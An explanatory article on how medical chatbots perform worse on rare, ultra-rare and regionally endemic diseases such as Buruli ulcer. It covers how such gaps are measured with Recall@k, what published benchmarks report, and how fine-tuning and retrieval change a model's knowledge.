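# Gaps in what medical chatbots know about rare and regional diseases, and how fine-tuning and retrieval address them

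## What a knowledge gap is in a medical chatbot

A medical chatbot is a program that answers health questions in ordinary language. Most now run on a large language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Some serve hospitals or community health workers, but many people ask a general chatbot such as ChatGPT instead. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. The survey found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose, 25% to figure out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. If the chatbot is wrong, someone in that last group may never see a clinician who would have caught the mistake.

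A knowledge gap is a group of diseases or local practices on which a model is reliably less accurate than on common conditions. A single wrong answer is not enough to establish a gap. A low score on a set of difficult cases indicates one only if the same model did better on common conditions under similar testing.

### Weights and input

One of the two sources a language model draws on to answer a question is its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted until the model predicted text well. The training corpus is the text the model first learned from, before any adaptation. The weights hold statistical traces of this text rather than a full copy, and the traces are stronger for common diseases because far more pages describe them. Corpus frequency is how often a disease, or a fact about it, appears in the training corpus.

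The other source is the input, which consists of the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or records that the software has added. A model with weights *w* and input *x* assigns a probability P<sub>w</sub>(*y* | *x*) to each possible next piece of text *y*. Changing either *w* or *x* can change the answers.

Fine-tuning changes *w* by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as case reports from one hospital. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Retrieval augmentation changes *x* and leaves the weights as they were. When a question arrives, the software finds relevant documents or records and adds them to the model's input.

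ChatGPT combines the two sources when it interprets a user's medical records. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets US users connect their records so that ChatGPT can compare a new laboratory result with earlier ones. OpenAI does not use those records to train its foundation models, so a patient's potassium level reaches the model only through the input. How the model interprets that level, including whether it suggests an uncommon kidney disorder, still depends largely on the weights, unless the software also supplies a reference text on the disorder.

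A reviewer can read a guideline in the chatbot's input, check its date and replace it with a newer edition, but the guideline affects only the answers for which the software supplies it. Knowledge added by fine-tuning is present in every conversation. Nobody can read from the weights what they contain about a given disease, so the only practical check is to question the model and grade its replies.

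### Rare, ultra-rare and endemic diseases

A rare disease is one below a legal or statistical prevalence limit. Legislators set the legal limits to define which diseases qualify for incentives to develop medicines that would otherwise earn little because they have few patients. Article 3 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 141/2000* (2000) covers life-threatening or chronically debilitating conditions that affect no more than 5 in 10,000 people in the EU, or up to 225,000 patients in a population of about 450 million. The U.S. Code's *Designation of drugs for rare diseases or conditions* uses a headcount of fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, which is now roughly 6 in 10,000.

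Both laws also have an economic route. In the United States, a disease above the limit still counts as rare if a company could not reasonably expect to recover a drug's cost from US sales. The EU regulation similarly covers medicines whose sales would not cover their costs. The EU rules are about to move into a new law, Regulation 2026/2648. According to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from the European paediatric research network EPTRI, the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December 2026, and most provisions will apply from December 2028. According to *How the EU Pharma Package will reshape orphan drug regulation*, by the law firm CMS, the draft kept the limit of 5 in 10,000 and dropped the economic route.

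Neither legal definition has a separate class for the very rarest diseases. Here, "ultra-rare" means a disease that affects fewer than 1 in 100,000 people, which is one-fiftieth of the EU's limit for a rare disease. The European Medicines Agency (2026) counts more than 6,000 rare diseases and estimates that about 1 in 12 people in the EU has one. A chatbot with many users will therefore often get questions from people with rare diseases, though seldom from two people with the same disease.

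An endemic disease is constantly present in a particular region, where it may be common even though it is rare elsewhere. Buruli ulcer, for example, is a bacterial infection that usually starts as a painless lump and can destroy large areas of skin. Countries report only a few thousand new cases a year worldwide. When Ghana searched for cases nationwide at the end of the 1990s, it found about 2 per 10,000 people, which is rare by the EU's measure, but the worst-affected district had about 15 per 10,000, three times the EU limit. A nurse in that district has to consider Buruli ulcer as a likely cause of a sore arm, although a doctor in Oslo can reasonably leave it off the list. So a model's accuracy on "rare diseases", tested with cases from a European list, is little evidence of whether the model is safe to use in the nurse's clinic.

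### Five failures that look alike

Suppose a health worker in such a district describes a child to a chatbot. The child had a painless lump on the forearm, which opened some weeks later into an ulcer with overhanging edges. The chatbot suggests that this is an ordinary skin infection and recommends a clean dressing. The answer is wrong, but the error alone is not enough to identify the cause, and different causes need different fixes.

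One possibility is *a missing fact*, where the weights hold too little about Buruli ulcer to connect it with a painless lump. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on facts that seldom appear in training text, and reports that models often produce fluent false statements about them when they should express uncertainty. This makes missing facts hard to spot, because the reply to the health worker would sound as assured as a reply about influenza.

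The model may instead have *a wrong sense of how common the disease is*. A diagnosis depends on how well a disease explains the findings and also on how often it occurs among the patients in question. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after seeing the findings = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the findings occur with one disease than with the other. In an invented example, the child's kind of ulcer is nine times as common in Buruli patients as in patients with an ordinary infected sore. If the clinic sees one Buruli ulcer for every five ordinary sores, the odds are 9 to 5 in favour of Buruli, a probability of 64%. If it sees one for every 10,000, the odds are 9 to 10,000, a probability of about 0.1%. A model could hold every textbook fact about Buruli ulcer and still rank it far too low because its answer reflected worldwide frequencies.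 Adding the district's case numbers to the input might correct the ranking, but it would help much less if the model lacked the facts about the disease itself.

*Ignorance of local practice* can make an answer unhelpful even when the diagnosis is right. Doctors usually confirm Buruli ulcer with a test for the bacterium's DNA, but a small clinic may have to send the swab to a distant laboratory. Treatment takes two antibiotics over eight weeks, and one of them may be out of stock. A medically correct reply that assumes a well-equipped hospital is of little use to such a clinic. A training corpus might include national guidelines, which are published, but not this week's drug stock, so a model could not learn what is in stock even if it learned better from the corpus.

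A separate problem is *weakness in the patient's language*. A model might handle a case well in English but badly in Twi, a language widely spoken in Ghana. This is partly because models process text in pieces called tokens. A token vocabulary optimised for English breaks words from less-used languages into many fragments, which makes learning those languages less efficient. Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that models perform severely worse in Amharic and Sepedi. They also cite work on Indian languages in which models did worse on messages in Latin letters than on messages in the native script, even when the models appeared to have inferred the user's meaning correctly. A tester who checks only whether the model can translate a message could therefore miss the problem. Giving the model the same case in both languages and comparing the medical content of its answers is more informative.

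Finally, there is *failure to use a fact the model has*. The model correctly describes Buruli ulcer when asked what it looks like, but never mentions the disease when given the child's case. Badhe and colleagues trace some of this to the way chatbots choose words. The software commonly discards the least probable tokens and picks at random among the rest, so it may discard the name of a rare disease. This probably explains only a small part of the failure. A name with a probability of 2% would appear in only about one answer in fifty even if the software discarded nothing, so the larger question is why the probability was so low when the model had the fact. A model can also fail to use information in its input, as when retrieval supplies the right guideline and the model doesn't use it in its answer.

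The same model may contain little information about a disease, underestimate how common it is locally, and perform even worse in the patient's language. Fixing only one of these problems may barely improve its score.

### Scoring a diagnosis and checking a conversation

Researchers often use vignettes, which are short written patient cases, to test how well a model diagnoses. Some instead give the model a list of phenotypes, which are observable findings in a patient, such as seizures or short stature. Databases often code phenotypes in a standard vocabulary so that programs can compare patients. One older kind of program, the phenotype ranker, only ranks diseases or genes by how well their recorded profiles match a patient's findings.

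The usual score is Recall@k, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the system's first *k* suggestions:

Recall@k = cases with the correct diagnosis in the first *k* suggestions ÷ all cases

Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-RD*, used this measure under the name Hit@k. They took the records of 145 hospital patients in whom medical students had confirmed 192 rare disease diagnoses. They gave five openly available models each patient's findings, about 128 per patient on average, and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best performer, Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, ranked 39 of the 192 diagnoses first (a Recall@1 of 20%), 69 in the top five (a Recall@5 of 36%) and 77 in the top ten (a Recall@10 of 40%). Raising *k* from 1 to 10 thus doubled the model's apparent accuracy on the same patients. A high Recall@10 may be good enough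 for a specialist who wants ideas to investigate, but it is much less reassuring for a patient who reads only the first suggestion.

Badhe and colleagues cite this result as evidence that models do well on common conditions and poorly on rare ones. But the test included no common conditions, so it shows poor performance on rare diseases without measuring the size of the gap. Eiz AlDin and colleagues suggest that most misses came from poor ranking and not from missing patient information, since patients' records typically contained at least one finding that matched the correct disease. One match is weak evidence, because by their own count a single finding can belong to more than a thousand diseases, and the patients whose diseases the models found had considerably more matching findings than the others. The misses could reflect atypical patients, facts the models lacked, or facts they had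 but failed to use, and Recall@k cannot distinguish between these causes.

Recall@1 also doesn't measure what happens before the diagnosis. Clinical dialogue is a conversation in which a patient or health worker describes a problem to the system and each asks and answers questions. Factual consistency means that the system's statements agree with a trusted source and with one another throughout that conversation. For example, the mother of the child with the ulcer might talk to a chatbot herself. Early on it tells her that the infection spreads easily by touch, so she keeps the child away from his sisters. Several messages later it tells her, correctly, that people hardly ever catch it from one another. It then names Buruli ulcer and says that two weeks of antibiotics will cure it. The diagnosis counts as correct on Recall@1, even though the chatbot contradicted itself and a family that followed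 its advice would stop treatment six weeks early.

Longer conversations are more likely to contain errors. If each statement had a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a conversation with twenty statements would be free of error only 36% of the time (0.95^20). Real errors are not independent, since one false premise tends to produce several false statements, so the calculation is only a rough guide. But it shows how a chatbot can get most statements right and still make errors in many conversations.

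Checking every statement takes clinicians a lot of time, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. A judge with the same gap as the model it grades may miss that model's errors and, for instance, accept two weeks of treatment as correct. The safeguard during actual use is deferral, which means withholding endorsement of the system's answer and passing the case to a clinician. Its timing matters as well as its accuracy, because a handover at the end of the mother's conversation would come after she had separated the children.

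## Testing a model on rare diseases

Some rare diseases are hundreds of times as common as others, so a single score for "rare diseases" can hide a large gap in accuracy between them. In August 2026, *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' accuracy at different levels of rarity, and its method is a good guide to the choices a tester faces.

### Building the test

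The tester first needs patients whose diagnosis is certain. Jiang and colleagues used Phenopacket Store, a public collection of 10,374 patient records that curators compiled from published case reports. Each record lists the patient's findings as terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of about 18,000 phenotypes. The record also gives the confirmed diagnosis as a code from OMIM, a catalogue of inherited diseases. Tests that use these records therefore leave out rare infections such as Buruli ulcer.

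Hospital notes are closer to everyday care, but someone has to find the rare diseases in them. Diagnosis codes from the general ICD system are a poor way to find them, since more than half of the entries in Orphanet, a European database of rare diseases, have no direct ICD equivalent. For MIMIC-RD, Eiz AlDin and colleagues instead had a language model search the notes of 1,000 patients, and it flagged rare diseases in 223 patients. Four medical students then read each mention in context, and the final test includes only the mentions that at least three students accepted. The students never saw diseases that the model failed to flag, so the test may under-represent the diseases that such models recognise worst.

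Next, the tester sorts the diagnoses by prevalence. Jiang and colleagues used Orphanet's prevalence classes to form an ultra-rare group and a "less rare" group (at least 1 in 100,000 people). Orphanet documents a prevalence for only 372 of the 780 diseases in the collection, so they put the others in a third group. If they had counted the undocumented diseases as less rare, those diseases would have made up 57% of that group and lowered the models' accuracy on it from about 40% to about 19%, removing much of the gap between it and the ultra-rare group.

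The tester has to decide whether the disease a model names is the same as the confirmed diagnosis. People often disagree about this. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, cite a study of 80 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which two graders agreed on only 66% of the scores. Reese's team instead used software that looks for the model's answer among the names and synonyms in Mondo, an ontology that combines several disease vocabularies. If the answer isn't there, the software takes the closest name, provided it is similar enough. A broad answer counts as correct if the true disease is a close subtype of it, so "geleophysic dysplasia" earns credit for a patient with geleophysic dysplasia 2. That is reasonable when the model sees no genetic data, because the subtypes can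 look alike. *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes a stricter rule, which rejects any match that changes a numbered subtype, so scores under the two rules are not comparable.

Software can also miss correct answers, and if it misses more of them for rarer diseases, it exaggerates the gap in scores. Jiang and colleagues tested their software by giving it alternative names for known diseases. It found the right code for 50% of the names of less rare diseases and 40% of the names of ultra-rare ones, so it did widen the gap somewhat. They then made the generous assumption that the software had recognized only 40% of the correct answers on ultra-rare diseases. This raised the best small model's score on those diseases from 4.6% to 11.6% (4.6 ÷ 0.396), still far below the 39% it had scored on less rare diseases.

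Having clinicians read a sample of the problem answers also helps. In *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis*, two experts classify each answer without knowing which model or patient it came from. The categories are an invented name, a name the software missed, a name at the wrong level of detail, a real disease outside OMIM, and a formatting failure. Only an invented name is clearly a medical error by the model.

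### Results by prevalence class

Jiang and colleagues drew 2,000 records at random, 939 of them from patients with ultra-rare diseases. For each record, they gave every language model the same list of findings, without the text of the case report or any genetic results, and asked for five diseases in order of likelihood. The table gives Recall@1 and Recall@5 in percent, with a dash where they reported no Recall@5.

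| System | Less rare, Recall@1 | Less rare, Recall@5 | Ultra-rare, Recall@1 | Ultra-rare, Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small open models** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.5 | 42.8 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5 | 47.3 | 4.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6 | 43.4 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2 | 43.2 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 40.1 | 44.1 | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| BioMistral-7B | 36.0 | 36.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
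| InternLM2.5-7B | 32.9 | 41.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 7.2 | 27.0 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| **Medical models** | | | | |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 36.5 | – | 3.6 | – |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 35.6 | – | 4.2 | – |
| MedGemma-27B | 37.4 | – | 3.7 | – |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 46.9 | – | 7.6 | – |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 40.5 | – | 6.7 | – |
| **Large models** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5 | 49.1 | 15.8 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2 | 50.9 | 18.6 | 22.9 |
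| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5 | 53.7 | 22.4 | 26.6 |
| **Phenotype rankers** | | | | |
| The team's own ranker | 31.4 | – | 25.6 | – |
| Exomiser (ranks genes) | 21.2 | 42 | 13.3 | 28 |

The eight small models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a hospital could run them on its own computers. Seven of them ranked the right disease first in 33% to 41% of the less rare cases, but none did so in more than 4.6% of the ultra-rare ones. Yi-1.5-9B did badly on both groups. Allowing five suggestions helped little with ultra-rare diseases, so the correct answer was usually missing from the list. BioMistral-7B usually gave one name instead of five, so its Recall@5 partly measures how well it follows instructions.

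The decline continues within the ultra-rare group. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right in 46% of cases where the disease affects 1 to 9 people in 100,000, 18% where it affects 1 to 9 in a million, and 0.4% (about 3 of 703 cases) where it affects fewer than one in a million.

Medical specialisation made little difference. The best of the five medical models, Baichuan-M2-32B, reached 7.6% on ultra-rare diseases, and OpenBioLLM-8B scored a point lower than Llama-3.1-8B, a general model in the same family. In MIMIC-RD, Eiz AlDin and colleagues similarly found that OpenBioLLM 70B ranked 9% of the correct diagnoses first, against 20% for the general Llama 3.3 70B, although Llama 3.3 is also newer.

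Size mattered much more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model with 1.6 trillion parameters, reached 18.6% on ultra-rare diseases when it answered directly and 22.4% when it reasoned first. This 3.8-point difference is partly due to missing answers. With reasoning on, the model returned a usable answer for only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare cases, and the missing ones were harder. On the cases that both settings answered, reasoning added 1.9 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was still more than twice as accurate on less rare diseases as on ultra-rare ones, but this gap was much narrower than that of the small models.

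The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better on ultra-rare diseases than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the newest model in this comparison. A hospital choosing one of them should rerun the test, since neither 4.6% nor 22.4% is a safe estimate for that model.

The phenotype rankers' accuracy did not drop as sharply on ultra-rare diseases. The team's own ranker was right in 25.6% of ultra-rare cases, against 31.4% of less rare ones, so at least some ultra-rare diseases can be recognised from the findings the models received. The ranker's lead over the small models is large, but its 3-to-10-point lead over the DeepSeek models could be due to chance.

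### Famous diseases and averages

All the figures in the table are averages per case, which means that a disease with many patients in the collection counts for more than a disease with few. The alternative is to work out the accuracy for each disease and then average over diseases:

per-case Recall@1 = cases with the correct diagnosis first ÷ all cases

per-disease Recall@1 = the sum of each disease's own Recall@1 ÷ number of diseases

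Suppose a test has ten patients with one famous disease and one patient with each of nine obscure diseases. A model that recognises only the famous disease scores 53% if every case counts equally (10 of 19) and 10% if every disease counts equally (1 of 10).

The less rare group in Phenopacket Store has 1,167 cases but only 81 diseases, and one of them, neurofibromatosis type 1, accounts for 405 of the cases. This is a well-known inherited disease, described in medical textbooks, that causes brown skin patches and tumours on the nerves. The ultra-rare group is spread more evenly across 291 diseases, none of which accounts for more than a tenth of the cases.

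When Jiang and colleagues averaged scores by disease, the small models' score on less rare diseases fell from about 40% to about 10%, while their scores on ultra-rare diseases hardly changed (0.7–4.6% before, 1.3–4.9% after). The models had been roughly 9 to 25 times as accurate on less rare diseases as on ultra-rare ones. By this measure they were roughly 2 to 6 times as accurate, because they also did poorly on a typical less rare disease. The ranker, which had scored higher on less rare diseases, now scored higher on ultra-rare ones (23.3% versus 12.7%).

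Neither average predicts accuracy in a particular clinic, whose patients will not match the mix in published case reports. A tester who knows roughly which diseases the clinic sees can weight the results accordingly:

expected Recall@1 = sum over diseases of (share of the clinic's patients with the disease × Recall@1 on that disease)

Most ultra-rare diseases have too few test cases to estimate Recall@1 separately for each, so in practice the tester would have to weight groups of diseases.

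The mix of diseases also helps to explain why published scores differ so much. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 results from 15 studies, with 39,529 cases. The average Recall@1 was 43% overall, 52% on the RareBench collection and 22% on Phenopacket Store. Diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million make up 29% of the diseases in RareBench and 53% of those in Phenopacket Store. On the Chinese Rare Disease List, where such diseases make up about 2%, the best model without added tools reached 64.5%.

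Prevalence alone does not explain the scores. Models scored 16–20% on a collection called MAC Medline and 32–46% on RareBench, although both have about the same share of these very rare diseases. MAC Medline has one case for each of its 301 diseases, while parts of RareBench have many cases of the same disease, so a few well-known diseases can raise RareBench's average.

*RareArena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected cases of more than 4,500 rare diseases from articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. Jiang and colleagues report that accuracy on these cases rose with how often PubMed mentions a disease and did not fall as diseases became rarer. Every disease in RareArena has at least one published case report, which may weaken the link between being rare and being obscure. In their own collection, Jiang and colleagues still found a gap between rarer and more common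 diseases with similar numbers of cases, but they had only 13 matched pairs. Sorting results by prevalence shows which patients a model serves badly but leaves open whether rarity itself is the reason.

### Cases the system may have seen before

Phenopacket Store, RareArena and most other collections consist of published cases, which may also be in the models' training data. A model could then give the right diagnosis for a published case without being able to diagnose a new patient. Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results in their review at high risk of bias, and the most common concern, affecting 18 of them, was possible overlap with the training data. None of the studies had tested a system prospectively, on new patients as they arrived. The hospital notes behind MIMIC-RD are less likely to be in the training data, since researchers have to apply for access.

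Phenotype rankers have a similar problem, because curators write the disease profiles partly from the same reports as the patient records. Jiang and colleagues found that for 61% of the ultra-rare cases, the publication describing the patient was also a source for the correct disease's profile. Their ranker scored 49.4% before any correction. The score fell to the 25.6% in the table when they removed findings that only the patient's publication supported, and to 5.2% when they also removed findings that both it and other publications supported.

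The stricter correction probably goes too far, since it also deletes well-established facts about a disease. On 243 ultra-rare cases from three collections with other curators, the ranker scored 23% overall, but its scores ranged from 0% to 54% across the collections, so its true accuracy is quite uncertain. If its true accuracy is 5.2%, it would beat only five of the eight small models and fall well behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

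This uncertainty also affects the largest direct comparison with a traditional tool. Reese and colleagues gave 5,213 cases from an earlier version of Phenopacket Store to seven language models and to Exomiser, a phenotype ranker that diagnostic laboratories use widely. Exomiser ranked the correct disease first in 35.5% of cases and in the top ten in 58.5%. The best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024, did so in 23.6% and 36.8%. All three medical models did worse than the general ones, and one of them, MedFound-176B, ranked the correct disease first in only 0.1% of cases. The 2026 journal version reports the same main results, so the models are older than its publication date suggests.

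This comparison may overstate Exomiser's lead. Its profiles could share sources with the test cases, and several of the study's authors belong to the Monarch Initiative, which produced Exomiser. But the comparison left out Exomiser's main strength, combining a patient's findings with their genome. Given both, it ranked the correct gene first in 83% of 4,877 solved cases from a British genome project.

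The same tool, also working from findings alone, scored only 21.2% and 13.3% in Jiang and colleagues' test. These scores are not directly comparable with those from Reese and colleagues, because the two tests used different scoring rules and different cases. Jiang and colleagues required the exact gene among about 20,000, whereas Reese and colleagues accepted any close form of the disease.

### Findings that arrive after the diagnosis

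Curators code published cases after the diagnosis is known. By then doctors have looked for the typical signs of the disease and recorded them carefully, so the list of findings is more complete and precise than it would be at a first appointment. To estimate how much this raises scores, Jiang and colleagues deleted findings from each record, starting with the most distinctive. With 30% of the findings removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning fell from 18.6% to 5.6% on ultra-rare diseases, and the team's ranker fell from 25.6% to 16.6%. With half removed, the scores were 4.5% and 13.9%. Deleting the most distinctive findings first is a harsh test, but patients at an early stage of a disease often lack its most characteristic signs.

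RareArena measures the effect of timing more directly. Chen and colleagues divided it into a screening task, with 49,760 cases described before confirmatory tests, and a confirmation task, with 22,901 cases and complete information. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, was the best of ten models on both. It ranked the right disease first in 33% of the screening cases and 64% of the confirmation cases, and among its top five in 57% and 86%.

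*RareLens* (2026) reports a similar jump for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Across 8,567 cases, the model's first diagnosis was correct in 57% with information from the initial visit, and in 81% once it also had the laboratory and imaging results. The higher figure applies to patients who have already been sent for the right tests. The lower one is more relevant to a chatbot that talks to patients at home, though it still assumes a well-written clinical history.

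Hospital notes pose a different problem. The patients in MIMIC-RD had many times more findings than those in most collections, and most of a hospital patient's findings may be unrelated to the rare disease. Some probably also date from after the diagnosis, because Eiz AlDin and colleagues took the findings from discharge summaries. The low scores on MIMIC-RD therefore reflect irrelevant or late findings in the records as well as the models' knowledge of the diseases.

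### Common diseases and human doctors

The "less rare" diseases in these tests are still rare. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) directly compares a rare disease with a common one. The study used 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a very common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that inflames cartilage in places such as the ears, nose and windpipe. Four Chinese models from 2024 and early 2025 suggested up to three diagnoses based on the patient's initial information, then gave a final answer after receiving examination results.

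| Model | COPD, first suggestion | COPD, final answer | Polychondritis, first suggestion | Polychondritis, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 93% | 32% | 71% |
| Doubao 1.5 | 82% | 89% | 36% | 79% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 89% | 93% | 11% | 25% |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 (medical) | 89% | 82% | 7% | 29% |

All four models recognised COPD almost at once, so more information could add little. With polychondritis, the extra results more than doubled every model's accuracy, but Kimi and Leftdoctor still missed about three in four cases. Testing on COPD alone would have made the four models look about equally good.

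Wang and colleagues also read the 55 wrong final answers on polychondritis. The most common error, made 21 times, was ignoring negative evidence, such as a normal test result that ruled out the model's diagnosis. In 9 answers, the model identified signs of polychondritis but still chose a more common disease. This fits the misjudgment of disease frequency described earlier for Buruli ulcer.

However, the study compared only two diseases, so it cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of complexity. Polychondritis affects several organs and would be harder to recognise than COPD even if it were just as common. The samples are also small. DeepSeek-V3's first suggestions on polychondritis scored 9 out of 28, which is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 51%.

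Ao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported better results for the models in *Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification*. They collected 152 Chinese cases of 66 rare diseases and removed genetic results, biopsies and other findings that would have revealed the diagnosis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, included the correct disease among its five suggestions in 79% of cases, compared with 68% for Gemini Advanced, 63% for ChatGPT-4o, 57% for Llama 3.1 405B and 26% for "human physicians".

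That last figure comes from one doctor. Ao and colleagues recruited three senior kidney specialists, but two withdrew because the cases were so difficult. The remaining one had to diagnose metabolic, neurological and autoimmune diseases far outside kidney medicine, and could not always think of five possibilities. The models suggested the right rare disease more often than one experienced doctor working outside his or her field, but the result doesn't show how they compare with a specialist in the disease, or with a doctor who can look things up and ask colleagues.

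The polychondritis study and the 152-case study do not contradict each other, because a knowledge gap is the difference between a model's performance on common diseases and its performance on rare ones. Doctors have the same kind of gap, and theirs may be wider, since a generalist may never have seen a patient with most of these rare diseases. Suppose a model diagnoses 90% of common conditions and 40% of rare ones, while a generalist diagnoses 95% and 20%. The model has a gap of 50 percentage points but still diagnoses twice as many rare conditions as the generalist.

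That would not justify replacing the generalist with the model. In a clinic where 1 patient in 100 has a rare disease, the model would diagnose 89.5% of all patients correctly (0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 40) and the generalist 94.3%. Based on these invented numbers, it would be better for the doctor to consult the model about patients whose illness remains unexplained.

*Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 somewhat newer models on an easier task, choosing a suitable hospital department from a list of 30 for patients with rare diseases. Across all 629 cases, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 71% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 70% and GPT-5.1 69%. On the 78 cases that people also attempted, the 14 models averaged 60%, three experienced nurses 49%, and three computer science graduates with no medical training 46%. The nurses had no special training in rare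 diseases and did barely better than the graduates, so outperforming them is a low bar. Many cases also had more than one acceptable department, and a model can send a patient to neurology without knowing which of several hundred neurological diseases the patient has.

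## Testing a model on the diseases and medical practice of a region

The tests above cover mostly inherited diseases, so the nurse in Ghana needs a different test. Translating a US medical exam into Twi would not be enough, because the questions would still describe American patients and the answer key would assume an American hospital.

### What makes a test regional

A regional test starts from the patients local health workers see. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 fictional cases of fever, generated from statistics on 1,200 visits to 19 health centres in Oyo State, Nigeria. Malaria accounts for 82 of the cases, bacterial meningitis for 30 and typhoid for 25. Other teams ask health workers to write the questions, so the test also includes the problems they find difficult and the words they use.

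The answer key should follow local guidelines for the relevant type of facility. *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for building a test for Kenya's dispensaries and health centres, which have to refer patients whom a hospital would treat. A tester can also include the clinic's drug stock in the case. For example, the tester could describe the child with Buruli ulcer twice, once with both antibiotics in stock and once with one missing, and check whether the advice changes. The studies below don't do this. At most, they ask graders how well an answer suits local conditions.

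Graders therefore need to know local practice too. A doctor in London might mark down the advice to send a feverish child to hospital before any blood test, without knowing that the child's clinic has no laboratory.

### Adding and changing facts about the patient

*Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues, 2024) measured how a model's diagnosis depends on each kind of information about the patient. Its dataset, TRINDs, has 11,719 prompts about 50 tropical and infectious diseases, all derived from 52 cases that researchers wrote from reference sources. A language model produced most of the other prompts by varying the patient's background, the symptoms or the wording. The extra prompts show how stable a model's answers are, but they add no new diseases.

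One case describes a 28-year-old man from Uíge province in Angola who keeps animals. He has fever, headaches, aching joints, a rash and confusion, and he sleeps during the day. The correct answer is sleeping sickness, an infection that tsetse flies spread.

Google's Gemini Ultra, a model from early 2024, named the right disease for 61.5% of the full descriptions. With symptoms alone, its accuracy was 46.8%, and adding the patient's age and gender did not help (44.9%). Symptoms combined with location and risk factors, such as keeping animals, gave the highest accuracy. Removing only the disease-specific symptoms from the full descriptions lowered accuracy to 44.5%, so context did not make up for vague symptoms.

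The team then changed every patient's location to San Francisco. Accuracy generally fell, but it fell least when the model also had all the symptoms and risk factors. Some of this drop reflects sound reasoning, since a disease is less likely where it is rare. The danger arises when the location is misleading, such as when an app detects that a patient is in San Francisco but has no record that he flew in from Angola last week. Changing the patient's race or gender made no statistically significant difference, although a test with about 50 cases per version could easily miss a small effect.

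Asiedu and colleagues contrast the 61.5% on TRINDs with reported scores of about 90% on US exam questions. This difference overstates the gap in knowledge, because the exam questions are multiple choice, while TRINDs requires the model to name the disease. *Benchmarking LLMs for global health* (Asiedu, 2025) reports that the later Gemini 1.5 also scored lower on TRINDs than on US exams. Google has since replaced that model as well.

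Seven specialists in tropical diseases and public health answered the same 52 questions without looking anything up. Gemini Ultra scored higher than the average of the five highest-scoring specialists, and higher than their majority vote. But if a question counts as correct when any of the five got it right, the five outscored the model. For instance, most of the specialists recognised avian influenza, which the model had trouble with.

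Gemini's accuracy on the thousands of variants rose significantly when the team put the original cases and their answers into the prompt. The variants derive from those cases, so the prompt nearly contained the answers. The gain was smaller on variants that also changed the symptoms. These results are weak evidence that a few solved examples would help with a disease missing from the list.

### Leishmaniasis and Chagas disease

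Visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease spread by sandflies, causes prolonged fever, an enlarged liver and spleen, and low blood counts, so it can look like a blood cancer. *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy* (da Silva, Schwingel and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 12 patients with this disease and 12 with Chagas disease, another parasitic infection, from a hospital in north-eastern Brazil, where both diseases are endemic. Four models received the cases in Portuguese and suggested five diagnoses for each.

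GPT-4o listed Chagas disease in all 12 cases and leishmaniasis in 10 or 11 of 12, depending on whether the prompt told the model it was a male or a female doctor. Meditron-70B, a model with extra training on medical texts, identified each disease in only two or three of its 12 cases. The tests took place in summer 2024, so all four models tested are now old.

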